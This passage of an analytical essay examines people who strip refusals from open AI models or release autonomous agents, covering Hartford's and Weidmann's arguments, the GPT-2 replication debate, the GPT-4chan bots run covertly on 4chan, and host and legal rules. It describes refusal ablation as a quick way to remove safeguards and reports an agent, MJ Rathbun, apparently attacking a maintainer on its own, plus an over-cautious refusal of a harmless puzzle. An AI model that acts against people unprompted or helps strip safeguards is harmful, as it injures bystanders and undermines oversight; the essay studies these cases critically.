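Dabit's argument has the same weakness as praise of historical mavericks: people remember the strange projects that worked and forget the rest. It also doesn't explain why a test of self-supporting agents had to be open to everyone from the first day. Christopher, who wants more experiments like Wen's, would run them in controlled settings and use the results to study the risks. Fifty agents with a spending limit and published accounts would have been better evidence on whether an agent can cover its own costs than thousands that nobody was tracking.

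Wen's openness is similarly limited. He published the code, so anyone can study the design, copy it or suggest improvements. But he didn't reveal which agents made money or how, and a community watching for fraud or manipulation would need to know that first.

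## Why they did it: stated reasons and private rewards

Dabit and Wen defended Automaton as an experiment that others could learn from. People who publish uncensored models more often appeal to freedom. Hartford made an early version of their case in *Uncensored Models* (2023). Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program that automated refusal ablation, later added an argument about power.

Hartford first concedes that a popular chatbot anyone can open in a browser should resist answering dangerous questions, and that refusals protect the company behind it from legal and political trouble. His argument is about models that people download and run themselves. He uses "alignment" for all the values and limits that training gives a model, including both a political slant and a refusal to explain bomb-making. Several of his arguments are much stronger against the slant than against the refusal.

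### No single set of values

Hartford observed that many open-weight chatbots of the time had learned to converse from ChatGPT's answers, and so had picked up American popular culture, a respect for American law and what he saw as a liberal and progressive bias. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model. He denied that there was "one true correct alignment", and said that even if there were, it needn't be OpenAI's.

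People with very different politics share this complaint. Simanowski's German radio essay *KI und Werte* describes right-wing Americans who accuse ChatGPT of "wokeness" and critics in the global South who accuse AI systems of quietly spreading Western norms. No single model could satisfy both groups, so Hartford has a good reason for wanting many models with different values.

Wanting a variety of values is a weaker reason for wanting a model that refuses nothing. Democrats and Republicans disagree about abortion and taxes, but few people in either party want a chatbot to help a stranger build a bomb. Hartford says that spreading such instructions is not a worthy goal. Someone who cared only about the variety of values could change a model's political answers and leave most of its refusals alone.

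He replies that values should be "composable", meaning that each group should be able to assemble its own. He thinks this requires starting with a chat model that has no alignment in it, to which each group can add back the refusals it wants. If hobbyists kept the developer's refusals, everyone else would still have to start from one company's choices.

The technical part of this reply seems overstated. Safety training is shallow enough that a church or a political party could probably fine-tune an ordinary chat model towards its own views without first removing its refusals. An unaligned model may still be more convenient, since the developer's opinions won't show through.

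The larger problem is that anyone who downloads the model can use it without adding anything back, and the large number of compressed copies suggests that many people want to do that. A publisher who cared mainly about builders could give the model only to people who planned to build something. Hartford could fairly answer that he can't know in advance who those people are, and that screening them would make him another gatekeeper. But he would then be defending access for everyone, and would need a reason other than composability.

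Hartford later asked GPT-4 to criticise his essay and then to defend it, and published both answers in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. One objection was that if every group deserves a model, so does a hate group. GPT-4's reply was that the police should deal with extremists, and that restricting the tool could suppress free speech. This works when the extremists commit crimes, but it is less helpful with propaganda, which is legal in many places. A defender therefore has to accept some easily produced propaganda in order to let every group choose its model. Many people who value free speech would accept that, but it's harder to see why they should also accept weapons instructions.

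### Legitimate uses that refusals block

Hartford complains that many models won't help novelists write about rape, torture and murder, and he gives *Game of Thrones* as an example of popular fiction full of unethical acts. He also defends erotic roleplay, which is legal whether or not other people approve of it. He defends curiosity too, and says that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one and using it.

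Refusals could be crude. Hartford reproduces one given in response to a puzzle about a spy who hides the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success. The answer was that an AI assistant cannot help with illegal activities, including espionage. One example doesn't establish how often this happened.

Other blocked uses are professional. In the NPR report that WYSU carried, Schwartz, whose company sells AI security, said unrestricted models help catch bad actors and research computer security. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said the police could use an unrestricted model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

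All of these people have a reason to want fewer refusals, but none needs a model that never refuses. A thriller can include a convincing bomb-maker without a working recipe. The police can arrange access to a special model without everyone else getting it, as they do with other dangerous materials.

Defenders of uncensored models make a good argument that any limit that stops a criminal will also stop some crime writers, because both can type the same sentence and a model has no reliable way to tell them apart. Unlike the company that trained the model, the user knows the purpose of the request, so perhaps the user should decide.

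The strength of that answer depends on the subject. Suppose, as an arbitrary figure, that one in 10,000 people who ask about something intends harm. Refusing them all fails 9,999 people to stop one, which is worthwhile only if stopping that one prevents more than 9,999 times the harm of a needless refusal. It almost certainly doesn't for a torture scene in a novel, but it might for a method of killing hundreds of people, if the person couldn't easily find the method elsewhere.

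Hartford is probably right about fiction, sex and most morbid questions. His point about curiosity also holds for curious people, but someone who publishes a model can't limit it to them, or tell from the honest majority what the other users will do.

### "It's my computer"

One of Hartford's arguments is that a model running on a machine he owns should do what he wants, just as his toaster toasts when he wants, his car goes where he wants and his knife cuts what he wants. When he asks it a question, he says, "I do not want it arguing with me."

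This is a strong argument for what he does at home. Modifying a model and keeping it private is close to adjusting one's own toaster. The owner could still use the model to hurt somebody, but the wrong would be that use, not owning the model.

Hartford's ownership of his own computer doesn't justify publishing the model for other people to run on theirs. A defender would reply that if those people are also entitled to an obedient model on their own computers, the publisher is only giving them something they were free to make. This reply would be enough if only the people who downloaded the model could be harmed. But a victim of fraud committed with the model may never have heard of it, and the downloaders can't consent for her.

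The comparison with a knife has the same weakness. A knife can usually injure only people near whoever holds it, while someone with a language model can write to thousands of people in other countries in an afternoon. The defence that GPT-4 produced for Hartford compares models with cars instead, since society lets people drive and punishes those who break the rules. But drivers need licences and cars need number plates, so the police know who may drive and can trace a car after a crash. Nobody licenses the users of downloaded models, and the police have much less to trace when a model runs offline.

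Weidmann told NPR that AI is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. This is a better comparison than the knife because a search engine also has a wide reach. Libraries and the internet have helped plenty of criminals, yet hardly anyone thinks their founders did wrong, which shows that wide reach alone isn't a reason to withhold something.

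Hunter noticed, however, that some of the ablated models he had seen responded to the idea of making a bomb with cheerful praise, whereas a search engine returns a page about explosives. He worried about how that praise might affect someone with no other company. He was describing his impression of demonstrations, not a measured effect on users, so the question still needs study.

Whether an uncensored model is more like a library or something worse depends on what the original model knew and how much the user could have found without it. The property argument can't settle this, because it applies equally to a weak model and to one that could help with a biological weapon.

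### Who gets the unrestricted models

Weidmann mainly objected that a "very small set of entities", the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable. He told NPR that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". He was working to keep his program available in case platforms such as Hugging Face began to remove ablated models.

He returned to the subject in his last public post, shortly before he died in November 2026. The Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead* reports his warning that AI could gradually become the lens through which people see the world. According to Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»*, he thought that control of the models might therefore threaten freedom of thought as well as freedom of speech. This makes sense if people come to rely on models when they form their opinions, because a company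 that adjusts a popular model can then affect which ideas millions of people consider, not just which ones get published.

Part of this is already true. The company that trains a model can make a version without refusals at any time, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful work to test its limits. Governments can ask for special access. So a rule requiring refusals only in the public's models would not affect the strongest institutions.

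But refusals are only a small part of those institutions' strength. The institutions also have more computing power, more data and better models, and an uncensored model on a laptop gives its owner none of these. The benefit to the public also depends on which refusals hobbyists remove. Honest answers about a government or a company can help citizens hold it to account, but instructions for making a poison mostly help people who want to poison somebody, and their victims are rarely powerful.

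Weidmann's side can answer that nobody knows which subjects a future government will call dangerous. Chinese rules already restrict discussion of Tibet, and an uncensored Qwen model may answer questions about it that the original would not. If people wait for worse abuses before making unrestricted models, the tools may be illegal by then or the weights unavailable. On this view, uncensored models are insurance, and it helps that nobody, including a government, can recall them.

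Insurance against censorship is the best argument for publication, but it supports publishing some models more than others. It justifies publishing a model that discusses politics, history, law and science freely, but not obviously one that will write a script for defrauding pensioners. Removing refusals selectively is harder than removing them all. It would also require somebody to choose which refusals to keep, and Weidmann objected to that.

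A hobbyist who publishes a model that refuses nothing makes a decision alone for everyone it might affect, whereas Weidmann complained that a few companies were deciding. He could reply that he added an option without forcing it on anyone, while a company takes options away. That is true for people who want to use the model, but people whom its users might harm have no choice in the matter.

### Other motives

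A good argument for removing safety training or launching an autonomous agent may not be the reason a hobbyist did it. There is some evidence for at least six motives across the main cases, but none of it is conclusive.

| Motive | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Hartford defended uncensored models in public and under his own name | People can find principles for something they already wanted to do |
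| Curiosity | Ayrey spent his evenings on strange conversations with Claude months before anyone gave Truth Terminal money | This explains the hobby better than the decision to give the bot a public account |
| Humour | Hartford's reasons for having uncensored models include "the lulz", internet slang for laughs | The remark may itself be a joke |
| Attention | ChaosGPT's operator recorded the program at work and put the video on YouTube | The recording also let other people see what the program did |
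| Money | Wen's company rents out the servers that Automaton's agents use | Founders often believe in what they sell |
| Malice | Shambaugh gives odds of 20% that MJ Rathbun's operator ordered or approved the attack on him | He thinks it much likelier that the agent acted on its own |

Of the six motives, malice has the least evidence among people who published models or launched agents, but it is easier to find among users. The NPR report describes a cybercrime forum where one member wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls and another recommended Weidmann's program. It also reports a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to research an attack on a building, though people in such places may boast. The argument about well-meaning people doesn't apply to those users, but it can still apply to whoever published the model or program they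 used.

Most of these people probably had several motives. Hartford argued from principle and enjoyed the joke, and his blog profile asks for donations by card or cryptocurrency. The Andreessen Horowitz grant came after he had published his first well-known uncensored models, so it can't have prompted them unless he expected a grant like it. Weidmann's public reason was the power of big companies, but he also told NPR, more personally, that he didn't want to work in the "stifling intellectual climate" they created. The Insider reports that he kept a tally of models and downloads and knew that Gemma 4 had taken him 90 minutes, so he may also have taken some pride in his speed.

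There is nothing shameful about wanting these rewards, and scientists also like recognition and need to be paid. But nearly all of these rewards go to people who act. Admirers can thank and fund the developer of a model they have downloaded. If a developer finishes a model, worries about it and deletes it, usually nobody else knows about it.

### How far to believe what they say

Hartford, Weidmann, Ayrey and Wen all gave reasons under their own names. Readers can compare them with what each man did afterwards, and a lie could damage his reputation. An anonymous operator avoids both that scrutiny and the risk to reputation. When MJ Rathbun's operator called the launch a "social experiment", nobody could check whether this person had run experiments before or had a grudge against maintainers.

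The timing of that statement is another reason for caution. Hartford wrote his essay before anyone could know how people would use his models, but MJ Rathbun's operator wrote to Shambaugh after the attack, when the operator had a reason to offer an innocent explanation. Calling it an "experiment" makes carelessness sound deliberate. An experimenter would normally have a question to answer and a plan to record the results, but the operator's messages to the agent were about five or ten words each.

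Anonymity can also make people more candid. The operator admitted to barely supervising the agent and to leaving it running after the attack, which a named person might have concealed. These admissions are more credible than the flattering parts of the same statement, because the operator had no obvious reason to invent them. Actions are even better evidence of motive. ChaosGPT's operator chose to make a video when they could have run the program in private.

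Even when honest, stated reasons come from an unusual minority of the people who publish uncensored models. People who write essays about their principles are presumably more principled, or more inclined to argue, than people who upload one file without explanation. Hartford's reasons are therefore good evidence of his own motives, but we can infer little from them about other publishers.

People may also misjudge their own motives. Hartford published in full the objections GPT-4 generated, which is more than many advocates do for their critics. But he said he had asked a chatbot because his human opponents tended towards "shrill demagoguery", and he concluded that his own argument was stronger and "of course, correct". The objections were general, such as the risk of misuse. Other people might have told him something he didn't know, such as what a particular model could do or who was trying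 to obtain it. An informed critic could also have corrected the objection that uncensored models might be inaccurate, since later tests found that ablation barely changes most models' scores on general knowledge.

### What a private reward does to the odds

The original model of the unilateralist's curse assumes good will, so motive affects whether it applies. A malicious person goes ahead however harmful they estimate the action to be, so asking them to consider what others think is pointless. Someone with mixed motives falls in between, and a small change to the standard example shows how much a modest reward can matter. The figures below are illustrative, not a published result.

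Suppose that anyone who carries out the act worth −1 gets a private reward worth 0.5 on the same scale, perhaps in attention or donations. They go ahead if their estimate of the act's value plus 0.5 is above zero, so an overestimate of more than 0.5 is enough for them to act, instead of more than 1. One person's chance of acting wrongly rises from 16% to 31%. If five people can act, the chance that at least one does rises from 58% to 84%.

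| Who gets the reward of 0.5 | Chance that at least one of five people acts |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% |
| One of the five | 65% |
| All five | 84% |

The reward is only half the size of the harm, and nobody in the example wants the harm. The increase for five people is the same as the increase from doubling the size of their errors.

These figures are the same whether or not people realize the reward is influencing them. One developer may knowingly count the publicity as a benefit. Another may care only about the public, but feel slightly more confident about a release that would make them well known. If that feeling adds 0.5 to their estimate, both developers will act equally often. Sincerity is little safeguard here, because the second developer would truthfully say that they acted on principle.

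A reward can also encourage good acts, but a group seldom needs one for that. If the act were worth +1, at least one of five people would do it 99.99% of the time with no reward. If only one person could act, the reward would raise the chance of a good act from 84% to 93%. Praise and money therefore do the most good when few people could do the work, which is not the case for publishing another uncensored version of a popular model.

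Rewards also affect who acts. If half of a large community stood to gain 0.5 and the other half nothing, about two-thirds of those who wrongly favoured the act would come from the half that stood to gain. An outsider who looked only at those who had published would overestimate the whole community's interest in rewards.

Someone who suspects this bias in themselves can correct for it by requiring more evidence before acting. In a group of five, each person had to reach an estimate of 1.3 to keep the group's risk at 5%. A person whose estimate may be 0.5 too high would need to wait for 1.8. Nobody can measure exactly how much the prospect of attention sways them, but they can ask whether they would still publish the model if they had to do it anonymously and nobody would ever thank them.

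A private penalty makes people less likely to act. If acting brought a penalty of 0.5 in blame or lost friendships, and nobody got a reward, one person's chance of acting wrongly would fall from 16% to 7%, and the chance that at least one person in a group of five would do so would fall from 58% to 29%.

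## What communities allowed and what they punished

When acting alone carries a penalty, other people usually impose it. They can criticise a developer, sign a statement against him or take his file off a website. They can also applaud him or pay for his computing. How they treated hobbyists depended largely on which of three kinds of norm they thought someone had broken:

- **Publishing norms** cover what people release, when they release it and who can get it.
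- **Use norms** cover what people do with a system once they have it, especially to others who don't know they are dealing with a machine.
- **Accountability norms** cover who answers for the results, which includes giving a name, replying to complaints and stopping a system that has gone wrong.

In 2019 the argument was almost entirely about publishing.

### OpenAI asks other people to wait

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI introduced GPT-2 and said it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It published a much smaller version and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Over the next six months it released two larger versions but held back the full model of about 1.5 billion parameters.

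OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full GPT-2 model went against the habits of the field. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, found that AI researchers expected one another to publish their software promptly along with their papers. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many researchers accused OpenAI of creating hype and damaging academic openness, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, a more careful response published the day after the announcement, made a case for release. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI was wrong, and wanted people from more fields to take part in such decisions.

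OpenAI could withhold its own GPT-2 file, but it had no authority to stop others from reproducing the model, so the delay would last only as long as everyone able to do so chose to wait. A small team could reproduce it, since the training text came from public web pages and OpenAI had released much of the code. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000.

### Who persuaded Connor Leahy

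In early June 2019 Leahy, then an undergraduate, announced that he had copied the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information. The secrecy also attracted him, because it was "much cooler to do something scary".

He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used around $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him free. He had almost given up because he lacked powerful enough hardware when staff at a Google programme for researchers asked what he was working on. He told them, and they offered him a much larger machine.

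Most people who responded to Leahy's announcement agreed with releasing the model. He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with its head of policy, Jack Clark, and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, using Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea as an example. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards, but he still leaned towards publishing.

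Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, persuaded Leahy with a different argument. Shlegeris conceded that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but he was worried about much more powerful future systems, whose makers would need time to check them. He argued that if researchers got used to respecting a developer's request for time, those makers would be under less pressure to rush. Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that the field's default had been "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not release his copy.

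His reasons were partly self-interested, since he also didn't want to become famous as the first person to break the new norm. Attention had earlier pushed him towards release, but now concern for his reputation gave him a reason to hold back.

Shlegeris's argument has a drawback, because people who follow it would hold back even a model they believe is safe. If developers ask for caution too often over models that turn out to be harmless, other researchers may stop taking the requests seriously. The drawback was easier to accept in this case because OpenAI was asking for a delay of months rather than a permanent one.

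### How good his copy was

Leahy withheld less than he first thought. In *Addendum*, a note he published with his decision, he compared the two models on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text. The tests measure perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower scores are better.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
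| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his copy was probably less dangerous as a text generator than even the smallest model OpenAI had released. He had overestimated it partly because he let training material mix with his test material. But he believed he had found the faults and that they were easy to fix. Someone could have started from his file and saved a good part of the cost of making a better copy, so publishing it might still have had some effect.

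The copy was not full strength, which makes the episode a weaker test of restraint. Still, Shlegeris's argument did not depend on the copy's quality, and Leahy says he was "very tempted" to keep improving it but chose not to.

He had also nearly followed the principle of conformity, the rule that people should hold back unless the group's judgment supports the act. He explained his plan, asked for objections and waited. If he had just counted the replies, he would have published, but he changed his mind because the discussion gave him an argument he hadn't considered.

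### Why one person's restraint wasn't enough

In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-sized version, and OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". But even if six groups each had an independent 90% chance of withholding their model, the chance that all six would do so is only 53%.

Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their copy. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes them as master's students at the time. Their model performed slightly worse than OpenAI's full GPT-2 on most measures but better than the largest version OpenAI had released. It was the first model of roughly that strength that anyone could easily download.

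In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that withholding GPT-2 only worked if the model was hard to reproduce, and that two students with no experience of language models had shown it wasn't. They said an overwhelming number of people could do the same, so attackers would get such a model anyway. They argued that researchers needed one too, because the best tools for detecting machine-written text were large language models.

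They were right that many people could copy GPT-2, but for six months nobody had published a copy. The project also had help that most people lacked. According to Shevlane, Google provided about $500,000 worth of free computing, although most of it went on failed attempts to improve the first model. Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000.

The students had no conversation like Leahy's. They wrote several times to GPT-2's creators with technical questions and got no reply, but they didn't contact OpenAI's policy team about the release. The Google staff who supplied the computing had asked them to publish quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention. That advice protected Google from bad press but also reduced the chance that somebody would object in time.

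A month later, researchers at Salesforce published a slightly larger model, so even if Gokaslan and Cohen had waited, the delay might have lasted only a few more weeks. The Salesforce team had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, but not OpenAI. They asked users not to promote violence, hate or other harms, and acknowledged in their paper that the request was not legally binding.

### Where the norm held

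Several organisations that could have published a large model didn't, even when they disagreed with OpenAI. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the question. Hugging Face, later the main host for uncensored models, also promised not to release a bigger GPT-2 than OpenAI had. Rowan Zellers, who led a team that built a similar model to generate fake news and study how to detect it, told Shevlane he wasn't worried about the model. He held back the largest version for a few months because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way", and sent it to researchers who asked, after Googling their names.

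Shevlane thinks companies found restraint easier because their managers could block a release and their policy staff knew people at OpenAI. Students and academics had fewer such constraints. A norm that depends on managers and professional contacts is bound to be weak among hobbyists, who often have neither.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. One of its employees admitted to Shevlane that the copies in circulation had contributed to the decision. OpenAI reported that readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest model. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Researchers working with OpenAI had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

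Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it kept a model like the full GPT-2 away from malicious users for four to seven months. That is a fair judgment of the delay, but the delay may not have prevented any harm, since the full model turned out to be fairly harmless.

Leahy did not become an opponent of open models. According to Wikiwand's *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020, a group that first set out to replicate GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. EleutherAI later published a model called GPT-J, which somebody else fine-tuned in 2022 for a project that provoked a much angrier reaction than any copy of GPT-2 had.

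### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube audience, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages are common. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the total at 134.5 million posts over three and a half years.

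Kilcher then used the model to run bots on the same board without telling its users. The bots posted about 15,000 times in the first 24 hours. He improved them and ran them for another day, which brought the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads, according to The Next Web. The Next Web reports that the first day's posts were more than 10% of everything posted on the board that day, while Mellor applies the 10% to both days. These figures all seem to come from Kilcher's own account.

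Some users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was behind the posts. Empty posts eventually revealed the bots. The model was imitating people who had posted only a picture, but it couldn't post pictures.

Kilcher also published the model on Hugging Face. The Gradient (2022) quotes his documentation, which strongly recommended against using the model in the real world without understanding its behaviour and setting strict limits. He had already run it on a public forum for two days.

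#### What Hugging Face did

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before he uploaded the model. A staff member later said that a feature for restricting access wasn't ready, and that the company should probably have asked him to wait.

In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, a user called KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that posting to 4chan was "pretty bad and inappropriate" and that his staff would probably have discouraged it if Kilcher had asked. But after an internal debate, they had decided to keep the model as long as Kilcher warned people clearly about it and visitors could not try it on the page.

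Delangue thought researchers could learn from GPT-4chan, partly because it had done better than GPT-3 on a test of truthful answers. The Gradient found this unconvincing. On the multiple-choice part of the test, all of these models did worse than random guessing, so GPT-4chan may have scored slightly higher only because fine-tuning had made its answers more random.

Critics in the discussion pointed out that the condition about visitors did not address the larger risk. A visitor could produce one message at a time, but anyone who downloaded the model could automate thousands, as Kilcher had. Hugging Face rushed to release its feature for restricting access and soon disabled downloads completely. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the company considered the case unprecedented.

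By then people had downloaded the model over 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. In the discussion, one person who wanted the model for research complained about losing access, and another told them where to find a copy. The restriction probably discouraged casual visitors more than people determined to run a bot.

#### Condemnation and applause

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of experimenting on people, some of them probably teenagers, without their consent. She argued that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. She did not want to ban models like his entirely, but proposed that researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement before using them, as they do for sensitive medical data.

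On 21 June, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and hundreds of researchers and developers signed it. The statement, as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, linked the 4chan board to white-supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, also opposed unrestricted deployment but called a public letter against one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour".

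Kilcher called the project a prank. He argued that users of that board expect bots and foul language, that nobody had identified a concrete harm, and that people could do the same with existing models. He also noted that he hadn't published the code that ran the bots.

His defence works better for publishing the model than for running the bots. GPT-J and the posts he trained it on were already public, so a skilled person could have built something similar. The Gradient replies that he still saved others much of the work, and that he could have sent the model only to researchers who asked, as he did with the records of the bots' conversations. But he doesn't explain why he was entitled to use thousands of strangers in an experiment. Researchers ask for consent beforehand because they can't be sure nobody will be hurt.

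Users of Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum mostly liked the project, while commenters on Hugging Face and LessWrong were mostly critical. The video became Kilcher's fifth most viewed, with 143,000 views when The Gradient's article appeared, though he earned no advertising money from it. Oakden-Rayner, his best-known critic, received a wave of transphobic abuse for her criticism, and Kilcher condemned the abuse.

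### How uncensored models became respectable

Eric Hartford published WizardLM-Uncensored on the same host less than a year later, in a community that treated removing refusals as ordinary technical work. Hartford and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann used their own names, while many others used pseudonyms but kept the same account from one release to the next. A lasting pseudonym lets users judge a new model by the publisher's earlier ones, but someone harmed by a model may have no way to find the person behind the account.

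The community's main rule about accountability is that users are responsible for what they do, as Hartford wrote in his notice. The Salesforce team and Kilcher had attached similar advice to their models but could not enforce it. These notices warn honest users, who might otherwise deploy a model to customers without realizing what it could output, but they have no effect on someone who downloads the model for help with a crime.

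Hartford gave a fuller version of the norm in an interview. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* quotes him as saying that alignment belongs "in the hands of the service providers". This is sensible when an organisation offers the model to the public, because people can identify the organisation and complain to it. A person who runs the model at home is both the service provider and the user, so nobody else can set limits.

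The grant from Andreessen Horowitz in 2023 showed that respectable investors would support this work. It paid for the computing behind Dolphin, Hartford's version of a Microsoft model called Orca. The firm received no shares and didn't disclose the amount. Hartford told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the project. The firm's only condition was that it could decide whether Hartford should thank it when he released the model. It also planned a dinner for the people it had funded, hoping some would think of ideas for companies.

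The firm said its grants would let open-source developers continue without pressure to make money. By giving up control, it let Hartford follow his own judgment but lost a chance to check it. Google had done much the same when it supplied computing to Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen. In each case, a large company made the work much easier and left the decision to release it to one or two people. In the *OpenGPT-2* post, Gokaslan and colleagues thanked Google and said its help was not an endorsement of their views.

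### What hosts forbid

By 2026 Hugging Face had much more detailed rules than it had for GPT-4chan. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' policies, records a version of Hugging Face's content policy dated 11 May. *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* lists bans on sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without a person's consent, other people's private information, and material that infringes copyright or similar rights. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain.

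None of those categories covers a model merely because it answers every question, but another part of the policy could. According to ConductAtlas, users must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate sexual material exploiting children or material supporting terrorism. A text model that refuses nothing could probably write material supporting terrorism. If Hugging Face read the rule strictly, it could ask every publisher of an uncensored model what they had done to reduce that risk.

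Hugging Face doesn't seem to have read the rule that way. Thousands of models on the site are openly labeled "abliterated", and WYSU notes that people can download them and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub. Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate content outside the listed categories, and describes consent as "a core value" in those decisions. This may help explain why it tolerates these models, since a text model without refusals has no identifiable victim when somebody uploads it, unlike a fake nude image of a particular person who didn't agree to it.

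Politicians and journalists have pressed Hugging Face hardest about images. In a letter published in July 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited a test by AI Forensics in which seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the site readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the company says it removes models that break its rules, but also mentions reports of users uploading models that can produce non-consensual material.

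Enforcement has been slow even where the rules are clear. 404 Media reported in 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting about 5,000 models made to imitate real people without their consent. The models were still available more than a week later, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Those models had come from another host, Civitai, which banned them under pressure from payment processors. Civitai gave uploaders some notice, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save the files and upload them to Hugging Face. A ban on uncensored text models would probably prompt a similar effort. Weidmann was already preparing to keep his program available if hosts stopped allowing it.

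Hosts may not have removed uncensored text models on a large scale so far. One of the accounts that copied the most models disappeared from Hugging Face, but its owner may have deleted it.

### What the law asks of someone who changes a model

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 appear to treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as a new model's provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train, the threshold would be around 700,000 hours. People can remove a model's refusals in minutes on a laptop, so if this reading is right, practically no hobbyist would have a provider's duties.

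A threshold like this exempts people who adapt a model to a new language or a company's paperwork, and regulators could hardly supervise all of them. But it measures how much work a change takes, not how much it affects safety, and refusal ablation has a large effect on safety. Ordinary criminal law still covers people who use a model for fraud or threats, but they are usually not the people who published it.

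In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models uncensored through abliteration. A counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which the Department of Homeland Security supports, hosted the event. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said afterwards that he was frightened by how easily people could get such software on "kind of the black market".

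WYSU points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. Police have to search for the sellers in a hidden market, but legislators could set rules for these two well-known companies. Such rules would make uncensored models harder to find, and they might also push the most committed publishers towards hosts that are harder to reach.

### Which norms each person broke

| Person | Publishing | Use | Accountability |
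|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Planned to defy OpenAI's request, then respected it | No breach | Gave his name and asked for objections |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | Defied OpenAI's request, but followed the academic habit of openness | No breach | Gave their names and reasons |
| Kilcher | Disputed, since Hugging Face first allowed the model and then blocked it | Broke them by running bots among people who didn't know | Answered critics under his own name, but denied doing harm |
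| Hartford | Followed the norms of the open-model community | No known breach | Gave his name, but left responsibility with users |
| ChaosGPT's operator | Not the issue | A minor breach, through the program's threatening posts | Stayed anonymous |
| MJ Rathbun's operator | Not the issue | Broke them, first through matplotlib's rule that a person must be involved and then through the attack | Stayed anonymous and left the agent running |
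| Ayrey | Not the issue | Disputed, because the bot promoted a coin to traders | Admitted his control and disclosed his own holdings |
| Wen | Followed the norms of open-source software | Disputed, and Buterin rebuked him for weakening human oversight | Gave his name, but not the records needed to check his claims |

The strongest collective penalty was a statement from hundreds of researchers against Kilcher, who had used a system on people without their knowledge. Gokaslan and Cohen released a model despite a direct request to wait, and Hartford released one with a developer's safeguards removed, but neither release drew a comparable statement. Publishing a model may trouble people less because its effects are uncertain, come later, and depend on what others decide to do. Kilcher's system, by contrast, had already made 30,000 posts, and he had described them in a video.

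Penalties also depended on whether people knew whom to blame. Hundreds of people could sign a statement against Kilcher because he had put his name and face to the project. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator broke norms on both use and accountability but lost little beyond a GitHub account in the agent's name.

This gives people who expect criticism a reason to hide. If all five people in the earlier example could escape the penalty by acting anonymously, the chance that at least one carried out the harmful act would return from 29% to 58%, and nobody would know whom to talk to beforehand. Clark and Shlegeris could reach Leahy because he had announced his plan under his own name and asked people to argue with him.

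## What harm followed and what cannot be measured

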